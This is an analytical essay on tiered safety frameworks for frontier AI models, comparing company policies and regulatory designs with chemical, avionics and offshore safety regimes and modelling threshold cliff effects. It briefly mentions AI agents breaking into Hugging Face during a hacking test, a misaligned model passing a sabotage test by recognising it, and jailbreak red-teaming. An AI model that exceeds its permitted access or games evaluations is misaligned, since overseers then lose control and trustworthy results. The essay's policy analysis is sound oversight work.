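A company that sets its safeguards two years in advance does not know which product they will delay. Once a model is ready, managers can put a price on each week of waiting, and they will find it easier to believe that a missing safeguard is unnecessary. If the company committed to that safeguard early, managers who want to skip it must at least break the commitment openly.

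Fixing safeguards in advance also gives engineers time to build them. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build the ASL-3 classifiers, and it wants its Frontier Safety Roadmap to have the same effect. It also says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it could not reach it. OpenAI had written no Critical safeguards when Astra needed them, and finished them in a few hurried weeks.

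Outsiders can check a listed safeguard without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. They can also see when a company loosens a specific promise. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found that the earlier one gave twice the pace of 2020–2024 as an example of a substantial acceleration of AI research. The later one referred only to "historical rates", which is visibly looser because it drops the number.

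Requirements set early are often the wrong ones. Anthropic dropped or revised several of its first requirements within fourteen months. Its schedule of testing every three months led staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones or better methods. It had also planned to require ASL-3 for any model able to copy itself and survive on its own, then decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3. Keeping the original requirements would have used considerable resources without making anyone safer.

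The same can happen to safeguards against misuse. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Much of the early work on refusals relied on this method. A legislator might reasonably have made it compulsory in 2023, but the rule would not have covered the separate classifiers that Anthropic now depends on. It would also have given companies less reason to invent anything better.

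The list of safeguards tends to be blank for distant tiers. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them. The twelve frameworks scored lowest on safeguards against loss of control, with a median of 6%. Nobody yet knows how to specify most of these safeguards, so requiring a full list for every tier would probably produce bad lists.

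Companies also rewrite their lists when the commitments become inconvenient. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before having to meet it. In February 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards. By August it had removed the commitment and said only that it "may" show outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI or Google DeepMind, and point out that without one, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or is backsliding. A voluntary list therefore binds a company only while the company has more to lose by breaking it than by keeping it. Even then the list has some value, because the company has to change the text.

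### Leaving the safeguards to argument

A developer that has to argue for its model's safety must explain why the whole system is safe, not just complete a list of safeguards, and must address dangers that the rule's writers did not foresee. A list of filters on biology questions, for instance, would have been irrelevant to the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a hacking test. If OpenAI had needed to argue beforehand that the test was safe, someone would have had to ask what the agents could reach from it.

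With a fixed list of safeguards, a company that has installed everything on it can release its model, and a critic must show that the list was inadequate. Requiring the company to argue that its safeguards are adequate also shifts the burden of proof to the company, so missing evidence counts against release. This is sensible when the company has most of the expertise and nearly all of the data.

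But a company finds only the hazards it looks for. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve companies 0% for committing to search for previously unknown risks, and gave the other three no more than 10%. The burden of proof also means little until someone defines what would meet it. Anthropic asks for "a strong argument", and OpenAI asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk. Two careful people could disagree about whether the same evidence met either standard.

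The executives who judge the argument usually work for the company that wrote it. They may be sincere and still favour the answer that lets them release the model.

A company can change its risk estimate greatly by choosing among defensible figures. Suppose the company behind Heron estimates the harm the model might add in a year by multiplying four numbers: how many people will try to misuse it, what share will get past the filters, what share of those will build a working weapon, and how many people each weapon will kill. Suppose reasonable experts could put each number up to three times above or below a middle estimate. An author who always chooses the lowest defensible figure ends up 3⁴ = 81 times below the middle estimate without lying, and a hostile author who always chooses the highest ends up 81 times above it. With a range that wide, a company could argue for almost any release.

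A good safety case would expose such choices by listing its assumptions, so that readers could substitute their own. Few frameworks include a commitment to do this, and ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on stating the assumptions behind their assurance.

### How people received Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is the best available test of these claims because the same company has now tried both required safeguards and open argument.

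Many critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new design. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the company as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous, and treats the change mainly as a matter of trust. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of the rewrite, quoted an essay on if-then commitments and thought it would be odd if their promise of delay had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". The essay did warn that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone. Karnofsky accepts in his post that Anthropic was responsible for making the old policy look binding.

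Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view of the rewrite, mainly because losing the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have moved governments to act. They didn't expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and then justified the release.

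They became more positive after studying the policy closely. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause about competitors, which would tempt it to describe the added risk as small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something in return. They preferred the third option and especially valued the Risk Reports, because no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

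The disagreement depends largely on how much one thinks the old promise was worth. Williams and Freund never expected Anthropic to pause, so they think the company gave up little, while someone who had believed the promise would think it gave up a great deal. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to halt the general release of new advanced models fits the first view fairly well, since no commitment appears to have forced it. But the decision shows only that Anthropic will pause when its leaders want to. The old promise was meant for a situation in which they don't want to, which has not arisen.

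Even if Anthropic was right to drop the promise, it could have kept more of the advantages of fixed commitments. Williams and Freund suggest setting minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's safety goals and requiring board approval for any release above a certain level of capability. Neither depends on predicting which safeguards will work or on what competitors do. Both would cost little for a company of Anthropic's size, and the collective action problem that Anthropic cites does not easily explain why it adopted neither.

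They also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The evidence so far is mixed. Google raised its recommended security in April, but in May OpenAI left its requirement to halt development out of its compliance framework. It is hard to tie either change to Anthropic.

Anthropic still revised the policy four times in the first five months of the new design, and twice changed how it defines the threshold for automated research, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize". Leaving the safeguards open gives a company one less thing to rewrite, but it doesn't make a threshold easier to measure.

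Anthropic makes the most telling criticism of open argument, conceding that it needs a judge other than the author. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and concludes that third parties should probably decide which developers have to make a safety argument and which arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to align their standards of evidence, so that companies cannot benefit from the laxest. Until governments do this, Anthropic suggests that auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments voluntarily. This position is close to that of Schuett and colleagues.

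### Fixing the test and leaving the safeguards open

A rule can take a middle course between a list of safeguards and an open argument by fixing what the developer must show, which attackers the safeguards must withstand, and who reviews the evidence. Here are three ways to write the requirement for Heron's biology filters.

| | Listed safeguard | Fixed test | Open argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rule | "The model has live filters on biology questions." | "Outside biologists with a week and $10,000 each make 300 attempts to get complete weapons instructions, and none succeeds." | "The remaining risk is acceptable." |
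| What the company may choose | Very little | Any mix of filters, training, monitoring and vetting | Everything, including the test |
| Who can check it | Anyone with access to the model | A named reviewer, who chooses the biologists and sees the results | Anyone who can read the argument, if they accept its assumptions |
| Likely failure | Weak filters that satisfy the wording | Attacks that the test did not include | A company that persuades itself |

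If all 300 independent attempts in the fixed test failed, the result would show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing no success would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With only 60 attempts, the limit would be about 5%. These figures hold only for attackers like those in the test. If somebody published a universal jailbreak, later attempts would succeed together, so the company would still have to watch for new attacks and repeat the test.

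Anthropic had moved partway towards this design in 2024, when it replaced detailed ASL-3 controls with the results those controls had to achieve. It prepared for this version and met its requirements for Claude Opus 4. The best example of a tier that led a company to build safeguards early is therefore also evidence that a tier can do so without listing them. ASL-3 specified the attackers and required red-teaming results, but it had no pass mark and no outside judge.

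Anthropic's current policy sets a minimum for one safeguard. The company promises to keep its classifiers "at least as robust" as the first ones it used for ASL-3, though it can replace the technology. Schuett and colleagues similarly suggest that standards bodies could require a certain resistance to jailbreaks without prescribing the method. Stelling and colleagues looked in each framework for a measure of how dangerous a model is, paired with a measure of how well its safeguards must then work.

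Anthropic's objection that a pass mark would depend on monitoring and response applies only to a test of the filters alone. A rule could instead test the whole system by letting the biologists use ordinary accounts and counting an attempt as unsuccessful if the company detects it and closes the account in time.

A company could still rewrite the test, or exclude an inconvenient type of attacker from it, as Anthropic did with sophisticated insiders. A simple defence would be to apply any weaker test only to models whose training starts after the company has published the change. The company could then correct a bad test, but couldn't weaken one to help a model it was about to release pass.

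A fixed test binds a company only if someone outside it can say that the model failed and must wait. Such a reviewer is harder to arrange. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's newer policy goes further: reviewers of its Risk Reports may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. But the reviewers cannot reject an argument, and the separate yearly audit covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

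Fixed tests also work only where people know what to measure, as they roughly do for jailbreaks. A misaligned model might pass a sabotage test only because it recognised the test, so developers would still have to argue that their safeguards are adequate. A rule could at least fix in advance who reviews that argument and which objections developers have to answer.

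## How do other industries match assurance to hazard?

Other industries have long had reviewers who can tell a company to stop, and some also use tiers. The EU sorts chemical sites into two tiers by how much of each dangerous substance they hold. Engineers grade safety equipment by how rarely it fails, and aircraft makers grade software by what would happen if it failed. The UK has no tiers for offshore oil and gas installations, but a regulator must accept a safety case for each installation before it can operate. Tiers have been easiest to run where people can measure the hazard, the hazard changes slowly, and a regulator can refuse approval. Frontier AI largely lacks the first two conditions and meets the third only in part.

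### Chemical sites: two thresholds for chlorine

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), usually called Seveso III after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated in 1976, sets two threshold quantities for most dangerous substances. Every operator above the lower one must tell the authorities what it holds, take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, and be ready to prove at any time that it has done so. Its other duties depend on the tier:

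| | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine on site | 10 tonnes to just under 25 | 25 tonnes or more |
| Main document | Accident-prevention policy | Accident-prevention policy and a full safety report |
| Emergency plans | Not required | One by the operator for the site, one by public authorities for the area around it |
| Normal gap between inspections | Up to three years | Up to one year |

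The prevention policy sets out the company's aims and who is responsible for what, and some countries do not ask to see it. The safety report must demonstrate that the operator has identified the possible major accidents, taken the necessary measures against them, and designed, built and maintained the plant to be adequately safe. The step from policy to report resembles Google DeepMind's move from a risk assessment to a safety case, except that a public authority examines the safety report before the site opens. In either tier, the authority must prohibit a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient.

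The thresholds are based only partly on science. Wood (2009), in *The Seveso II experience in the application of generic substance criteria*, explains how officials chose them for the previous version of the directive. Under the general thresholds for toxic substances, chlorine would have had limits of 50 and 200 tonnes, but officials cut these to 10 and 25 because chlorine is widely used and has a bad accident history. They raised the thresholds for liquefied petroleum gas, partly to avoid covering too many sites, and adjusted those for ethylene oxide for "political reasons". Wood found no clear explanation for the general thresholds for toxic substances.

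Some of the boundaries were also hard to defend. Pentane, a common industrial liquid, boils at about 35 or 36 °C depending on its form and the test. With a boiling point of 35 °C, it counted as extremely flammable and 50 tonnes put a site in the upper tier, but with a boiling point of 36 °C, it counted as only highly flammable and the threshold rose to 50,000 tonnes.

The system works anyway, largely because an inspector and an operator can agree on how many tonnes are in a tank and on when a site has crossed a threshold. The European Commission (2016) noted in a draft answer to operators' questions that the directive makes no exception for sites that exceed a threshold only briefly.

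### Adding up several small hazards

A site can hold several substances, each below its own threshold, that are together as dangerous as a large stock of one. Seveso III deals with this by adding up each substance's share of its threshold. If q is the quantity of a substance and Q is its threshold, the site crosses the line when

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Take a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia, which has thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes.

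| | Quantity | Share of lower threshold | Share of upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 6 tonnes | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/25 = 0.24 |
| Ammonia | 25 tonnes | 25/50 = 0.50 | 25/200 = 0.125 |
| Total | | 1.10 | 0.365 |

Neither gas reaches its lower threshold, but the total is above 1, so the site belongs in the lower tier. If the site expanded to 15 tonnes of chlorine and 90 of ammonia, the total against the upper thresholds would be 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05, and the operator would have to write a safety report. Operators do this sum separately for dangers to health, physical dangers such as explosions, and dangers to the environment.

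OpenAI's framework has no such rule. It rates each area separately, so a model that falls just short of High in both biology and cybersecurity needs no High safeguards. Under the EU's code of practice, companies are meant to judge the overall risk as well as each separate one, but the code includes no method for adding the risks up. A rule for adding them would be hard to write. The Seveso sum works because a share of a threshold means roughly the same thing for chlorine as for ammonia, but nobody knows what share of a cyber threshold equals 10 points of uplift in a biology trial.

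### What Seveso has achieved

The European Commission's *The implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) counts 11,059 sites under the directive in 2022, about 43% of them in the upper tier. Between 2019 and 2022, nine countries together prohibited 67 sites, or 0.6% of all sites, from operating because their precautions were seriously deficient. Regulators can therefore have the power to refuse operation without shutting down an industry, although the low figure could mean either that the other sites were safe or that inspectors were lenient.

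Over the same four years, countries reported 62 major accidents. The European Commission's *Seveso report European industrial safety improved* (2025), a summary for the public, gives an average of just under 22 a year, but this appears to include 24 near misses. The Commission treats the low numbers as evidence that the directive significantly helps to prevent accidents. The directive may well do so, but the Commission has no comparable group of unregulated sites, and the count omits some accidents that were still under investigation. Most of the accidents happened at upper-tier sites, even though these are the minority, which suggests that the directive places the more dangerous sites in the upper tier.

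### Safety integrity levels: bands of failure probability

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It grades each safety function by how rarely it fails. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the four levels, each covering a factor of ten:

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk | Probability of failure per hour, if it works continuously |
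|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The hazard determines the required level. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the tank will burst if the valve stays open. If the company may accept one burst in 2,000 years, the valve can fail no more than once in 200 emergencies, so it needs to be at level 2.

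Hardware wears out at fairly predictable rates, so the company can check this against data. If valves of this type failed 20 of 10,000 tests, the failure rate is 0.2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12% to 0.31%, which lies entirely within level 2. Heron's trial, by contrast, gave an interval that covered all three of its tiers.

Software fails because of mistakes in its design or code, not because it wears out. Every copy contains the same mistake and fails whenever an input triggers it. Testing can reveal such mistakes but is a poor way to establish a very low failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in 10⁸ hours, as level 4 requires, a company would have to run it for about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure. That is about 34,000 years on one machine, or one year on 34,000 machines that all face realistic and varied conditions. If the company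 changed the program, it could no longer rely on the old result.

For software, engineers therefore mostly use the level to decide how rigorous development must be. A team that has followed the methods for level 4 has shown that it worked carefully, but it has not measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁸, although the number on the label can easily suggest that it has.

Safeguards on AI models behave more like software than like valves. A universal jailbreak works on every copy of a model, and attackers search for one, whereas nobody searches for the conditions that make a valve stick. The figures are still loosely comparable. Astra's results on OpenAI's hacking jailbreaks amount to a failure rate of 8.5%, which is in the range of level 1, although the test consisted of attacks and OpenAI had other layers of defence.

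### Aviation software: more objectives and more independent checks

Aviation deals with the same difficulty by setting requirements for the work done on software instead of for its failure rate. Its main software guidance, DO-178C, has five levels. According to SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, the level depends on the worst effect a failure could have, which ranges from many deaths and the loss of the aircraft to no effect on safety. Each level has a list of objectives, and for some of them the work must be checked by someone who didn't do it.

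| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Levels A and B have almost the same objectives and differ mainly in how many must be checked by a second person. Level C tests must run every statement in the program. Level B tests must also take every decision both ways, and level A tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

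A company does not strictly have to use DO-178C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the EU's aviation regulator, calls it "an acceptable means of compliance". A company that chooses it should satisfy every objective for its software's level, so it can't substitute a persuasive argument for a missing test.

Little direct evidence shows that the extra work at each level reduces failures. Serious software failures are so rare that researchers have few to compare, and software at different levels does different jobs. Nobody builds the same flight-control system to both level A and level C to see which fails more often. The case for the higher levels therefore rests mostly on engineering judgement and on the excellent safety record of airliners, to which carefully developed software presumably contributes.

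The levels also protect people only if someone has judged the possible consequences correctly. Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, as less than catastrophic. MCAS then contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The software pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor, as its designers had specified, so more thorough testing against that specification would probably not have helped. Similarly, demanding requirements for Critical models offer no protection when a company rates a model High that should have been rated Critical.

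Aircraft makers choose the assurance level for software before they write it, because they know what it will control. An AI company usually finds out what a model can do only after training it.

### Offshore installations: one trigger and an outside judge

Britain requires a safety case for every offshore oil and gas installation, whatever its size. It introduced the system after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), the operator of a production platform normally has to submit the safety case at least six months before starting work, and may not start until the regulator (the Health and Safety Executive, acting jointly with a government minister) has accepted it. For a mobile drilling rig, the period is three months.

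The safety case must show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and how serious each one is, and taken suitable measures to control it. It must also show that the company's management can maintain those measures. An independent specialist examines the safety-critical equipment, and the operator must keep a record of any reservations the specialist expresses about the plan for these checks.

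This is a single trigger because the rules apply to any operator that has an installation, without anyone measuring how dangerous the platform is. A large platform has more hazards to explain than a small one and so needs a longer argument. The work therefore rises with the danger, even though the regulations have no tiers.

The regulator keeps its power after work begins. The operator must follow the procedures in its safety case and review the case thoroughly at least every five years. If the regulator asks for a revision and doesn't accept the result, it can suspend the safety case, and the installation has to stop. The operator must normally submit any material change three months ahead and wait for acceptance. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a company needs no approval to change its safety framework.

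The timetable would be difficult to copy for AI. If OpenAI had submitted a safety case for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 instead of releasing the model, a six-month review would have lasted until March 2027, but the company had GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November. The regulations do let the regulator set a shorter period. An AI regulator could also accept one safety case for a family of models and review only material changes, but it would then have to decide which improvements are material.

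### Which of these conditions does frontier AI meet?

| | What decides the requirements | Known before the work is done? | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III | Quantity of each substance | Yes | National authority |
| DO-178C | Worst effect of a failure | Yes, as a judgement | Aviation regulator |
| UK offshore rules | Having an installation | Yes | Offshore regulator |
| AI companies' frameworks | Mostly the model's capabilities | Only as a forecast | The company itself |
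| US state laws | Training compute and revenue | Yes | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and code | Training compute, then the company's own tiers | Compute yes, tiers only as a forecast | European Commission, but it does not approve models in advance |

Frontier AI has a measurable quantity in training compute. Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, but so are tonnes, which Wood calls "highly imperfect proxies" for how much harm a substance could do. Compute also becomes a worse guide as algorithms improve, and capability tests are far less reliable than weighing chlorine.

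**A stable hazard.** Chlorine is as poisonous as it was in 1996, and the EU has kept the same two thresholds for it since then. Officials have had time to correct other entries after accidents. They redefined the categories for explosives after a fireworks depot blew up in Enschede in 2000, and those for ammonium nitrate after an explosion in Toulouse in 2001. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in three years, mostly without an accident to learn from, because the models and the tests kept changing. Known biological weapons are a partial exception because the pathogens change slowly. A company can therefore keep its description of the harm fixed while it updates its estimate of how much a model helps.

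Governments could pass a law creating an AI regulator with the power to reject a company's safety case, though no law can supply a reliable unit of dangerous capability or stop algorithms from improving. Britain's offshore rules are encouraging because they work without any scale of danger. But the offshore regulator can compare each new safety case with decades of earlier ones and with records of real accidents. A new AI regulator would have few of either, and would at first have to rely heavily on the companies to explain what a good case looks like.

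## Do tiers soften or multiply the jumps in obligation?

Tiers both soften and multiply the jumps in obligation. They replace one large jump in a developer's duties with several smaller ones, so a single mistake does less harm, but more models fall close to a threshold. Under simple assumptions, these two effects cancel out. Splitting a jump reduces the harm from errors only if one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount. In practice, the most abrupt jump so far happened mainly because a company had not written its next safeguards in time.

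### Jumps and slopes

A cliff effect occurs when a tiny change in measured capability, compute or revenue causes a large change in duties. Seveso III has one at 25 tonnes of chlorine. The last kilogram needed to reach that threshold adds almost no danger, but the operator must then write a full safety report.

Tax economists call such a jump a notch. Shaviro (2010) imagines a 10% income tax on people who earn $100,000 or more. If the tax applies to all their income, someone who goes from $99,999.99 to $100,000 owes $10,000 for the extra cent. If the first $100,000 is exempt, that person owes nothing at $100,000 and ten cents on each further dollar. Economists call the second design a kink because the total tax starts to grow faster at the threshold instead of jumping.

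An AI law could create either a notch or a kink at its threshold. Suppose developers had to use compute for safety tests once a model passed 10^26 training operations, and a company trained a model with 1.01 × 10^26. If the law required 1% of all the training compute, which is a notch, the company would have to use about 10^24 operations for testing. If it required 1% of only the compute above the threshold, which is a kink, the company would have to use 10^22, about a hundredth as much. Most duties in the actual laws and frameworks are notches, partly because some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, can't be scaled to how far a model exceeds the threshold.

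### One line at 100 or four at 25

Suppose 1,000 models are spread evenly on a danger scale from 0 to 100. Under a single trigger, crossing a line at 50 adds 100 units of obligation for the developer. Under four tiers, crossing each line, at 20, 40, 60 and 80, adds 25 units, so models above 80 carry 100 units under either system. The tests can be wrong by up to 2 points in either direction, and every error in that range is equally likely.

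Only a model within 2 points of a line can end up on the wrong side. The chance is 50% at the line and falls steadily to zero at 2 points away, so it averages 25% across that range.

| | One line | Four lines |
|---|---|---|
| Models within 2 points of a line | 40 | 160 |
| Models on the wrong side | 10 | 40 |
| Cost misplaced by each error | 100 | 25 |
| Total misplaced cost | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The misplaced cost includes both unnecessary duties and duties that should apply but don't. The total is the same under the ladder as under the single trigger because the ladder produces four times as many errors, each a quarter of the size. But the largest single error falls from 100 units to 25.

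That advantage shrinks when the tests are inaccurate. If they could be wrong by 30 points, a model with a true score of 39 might score 69 and cross two thresholds, which would misplace 50 units. The confidence interval in Heron's trial covered all three of its tiers, so using tiers would not have limited the error to one step.

The ladder may also fit the danger better, even with perfect tests. Suppose the right burden for each model equals its danger score, so that a model at 30 should bear 30 units. The single trigger would then be wrong by 25 units on average, and the ladder by 7.5. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber 2021) calls a law "smooth" if gradual changes in conduct lead to gradual changes in legal treatment, and "bumpy" if a small change sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes none. A ladder is still bumpy, but less so than a single trigger. But if the danger itself rises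 suddenly, such as when a model can first complete a whole attack without human help, one line at that point may fit better than four spread evenly.

### When one big error is worse than four small ones

If harm grows with the square of the misplaced cost, the single trigger's ten errors cause 10 × 100² = 100,000 units of harm, while the ladder's forty cause 40 × 25² = 25,000. But if harm is proportional to the misplaced cost and each error adds 5 units of harm through disputes and repeated tests, the single trigger's total is 10 × (100 + 5) = 1,050 and the ladder's is 40 × (25 + 5) = 1,200.

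When safeguards work in layers, harm plausibly grows faster than the size of the error. Suppose a model needs four independent layers, each of which stops 90% of attacks. With all four in place, one attack in 10,000 gets through. An error that removes one layer lets through one in 1,000, while an error that removes all four lets through every attack, or 1,000 times as many. The true difference is probably smaller, because real layers are not fully independent and a universal jailbreak might defeat several at once.

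The same is plausible for duties that a company bears by mistake. The company can absorb an unexpected week's delay, but a six-month delay gives managers a strong reason to contest the classification or rewrite the rule.

Splitting a large jump in obligation into smaller ones helps less when a safeguard is of little use until it is complete. A company that closes three of the four routes by which a spy could steal its model weights gets less than three-quarters of the protection, because a capable spy will look for the fourth. Small steps in security could then add cost without adding much safety.

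### More lines to game

The US Gas Guzzler Tax is an example of a rule with many small jumps. The tax on an inefficient new car rises in steps as its fuel economy falls, by an average of about $800 a step (Slemrod 2013, *Buenas notches*). A manufacturer whose car is just below a threshold can avoid a whole step by improving its fuel economy by 0.1 miles per gallon, while one whose car is far from a threshold has little reason to improve it.

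Sallee and Slemrod studied taxes in the United States and Canada that change at set fuel-economy thresholds, and found that cars bunched on the low-tax side. They calculated that the average tax reward for improving a car enough to cross a threshold was $4,720 per extra mile per gallon, while the benefit to society was about $800. After counting what manufacturers spent on these improvements, they found that the improvements did more harm than good.

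Pakistan's income tax also has many brackets, and the total tax jumps at each cutoff. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* explains that these jumps give people a much stronger incentive to stay just below a cutoff than a rise in the marginal rate alone would. Slemrod reports that some taxpayers, particularly the self-employed, did stay just below the cutoffs, but that most wage earners could not easily adjust their incomes.

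AI developers are more like the self-employed, because they run most of the tests that classify their models. A company just below a capability threshold could use weaker tools in its tests or choose the more convenient reading of an unclear result. A company near a compute threshold could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. With more thresholds, more companies could avoid one in these ways, although each would gain less by doing so.

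The same is true of honest disputes. Slemrod compares marks out of 100 with letter grades. Every student marked out of 100 has a reason to ask for one more point, while only those near a boundary have a reason to complain about a letter grade, though they will complain harder. In the example above, the ladder gives four times as many developers a reason to argue, but each has a quarter as much at stake.

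Small steps may also be easier to undo. Fennell (2021), in *Sizing Up Categories*, retells a puzzle in which ten law firm associates vote on the standard for partnership. They first agree to promote all ten. Then the nine strongest vote to exclude the weakest, the next vote excludes another, and eventually nobody becomes a partner, an outcome none of them wanted. The process would stop if the standard could move only in large increments. Similarly, a company that would never openly delete a 100-unit obligation might move four thresholds worth 25 units each, one revision at a time.

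### Three real jumps

One extra dollar of revenue can take a frontier developer over the $500 million line in the state laws and into the heavier duties. This jump results from the laws' design, not from poor preparation, but it is fairly gentle.

Accountants can measure revenue far more precisely than anyone can measure uplift, so few companies will misjudge which side of the revenue threshold they are on. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that crosses the threshold in September has until January to prepare. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists the penalty for registering late in New York as $1,000 a day, or about $90,000 for three months.

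A company could postpone a few contracts until January to stay below the revenue threshold, but a growing company would gain only a year. Splitting in two wouldn't help either, because the laws count affiliates' revenue. Jerusalem's property tax apparently lacks such a rule. It charges a higher rate on the entire area of any apartment above 120 square metres, and Slemrod has heard that some people buy two smaller apartments next to each other and knock down the wall between them.

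Anthropic's move to ASL-3 was a much bigger jump because the tier design grouped many safeguards together. Early preparation made it manageable, although Anthropic's late narrowing of the security standard may mean that some of that preparation was unfinished.

**Astra.** When OpenAI concluded overnight that it could not rule out the Critical level, its monitoring duties rose only slightly, because the rule it already applied to models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol worked like a lower tier. Security changed far more abruptly. OpenAI had to move many workloads to new environments before they could resume, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in.

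The problem was mostly unfinished preparation, since OpenAI had not specified the Critical safeguards. OpenAI said its response applied "the same principle" as its June 2025 preparations for the High level in biology. But in 2025 it described the safeguards before any model had reached that level, while in 2026 it was still putting the controls in place after the worrying results arrived.

The design also contributed, because OpenAI's table went straight from safeguards at High to halting development at Critical. An intermediate tier that required isolated training environments might have started the work sooner, but only if OpenAI had specified that tier's safeguards in advance. The company could have done the same for Critical without adding a tier.

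### What it costs to soften a jump

A safety buffer changes where obligations jump, but not the size of the jump. In the single-trigger example, five of the ten errors leave a dangerous model without safeguards. If developers had to apply the safeguards from a score of 48, every model above 50 would have them, but so would 20 models below 50 that don't need them. The total misplaced cost would double to 2,000 units. This is worthwhile if missing safeguards are much worse than unnecessary ones, as they are for biological weapons. But the effective threshold is then 48, and outsiders can check it only if they know the size of the buffer, which the EU code leaves to the company.

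Google DeepMind's alert thresholds spread the work over time but leave the obligation at the Critical level just as large. They also make the rules somewhat less clear, because the company can move the thresholds.

Precautionary activation, as with Claude Opus 4, lets a company adopt the higher tier's standards when its safeguards are ready, without waiting for a decisive test. But, as Anthropic found, outsiders can then no longer tell from the classification whether the model is dangerous.

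Phased dates reduce clarity the least, because it is easy to check whether a date has passed. Illinois, for instance, delays its framework and audit requirements until 2028. Delay suits paperwork and audits better than safeguards, since a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous from the day it is released.

A legislature could also replace a jump with a sliding scale. When the US government extended a tax credit for first-time home buyers in 2010, it replaced a sharp income limit with a gradual reduction, as Slemrod describes. Fox and Goldin (2020) argue in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* that such scales are often feasible and often serve the aims of tax policy better. An AI law could require developers to spend 0.1% of their revenue above $500 million on outside review. A company with $600 million in revenue would spend $100,000, and one with $5 billion would spend $4.5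 million.

Capability is harder to put on a sliding scale than revenue or compute, because models with different strengths can't always be ranked by overall danger. A model that is strong in biology and weak in hacking is neither clearly more nor clearly less dangerous than one with the opposite strengths. *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* (2021) argues that courts sort cases into two categories for a similar reason: they generally cannot rank the cases in between.

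Discretion can soften a jump when neighbouring tiers allow similar treatment. In Kolber's example, manslaughter carries up to ten years in prison and murder carries eleven years to life. If a jury wrongly chooses murder in a borderline case, the judge can limit the error to about a year by imposing an eleven-year sentence. A regulator could similarly require nearly the same safeguards just above a threshold as just below it. But companies would find the regulator's decisions harder to predict, and under the voluntary frameworks the discretion belongs to the company that bears the costs.

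A clear rule is sometimes worth having even if it fits the cases poorly. Kolber accepts that US police need a simple rule for when they can arrest someone without a warrant, and that the line between felonies and lesser crimes provides one, even though it only roughly matches how serious offences are.

### Does a high cliff make companies prepare?

One defence of sharp jumps is that they force companies to prepare. Anthropic hoped its original policy would be an "internal forcing function" by making safeguards a requirement for launching and training models, and ASL-3 did work that way. A gradual rule might never have created a deadline. Slemrod suggests that notches may attract more attention than smooth schedules, but notes there is little evidence for this.

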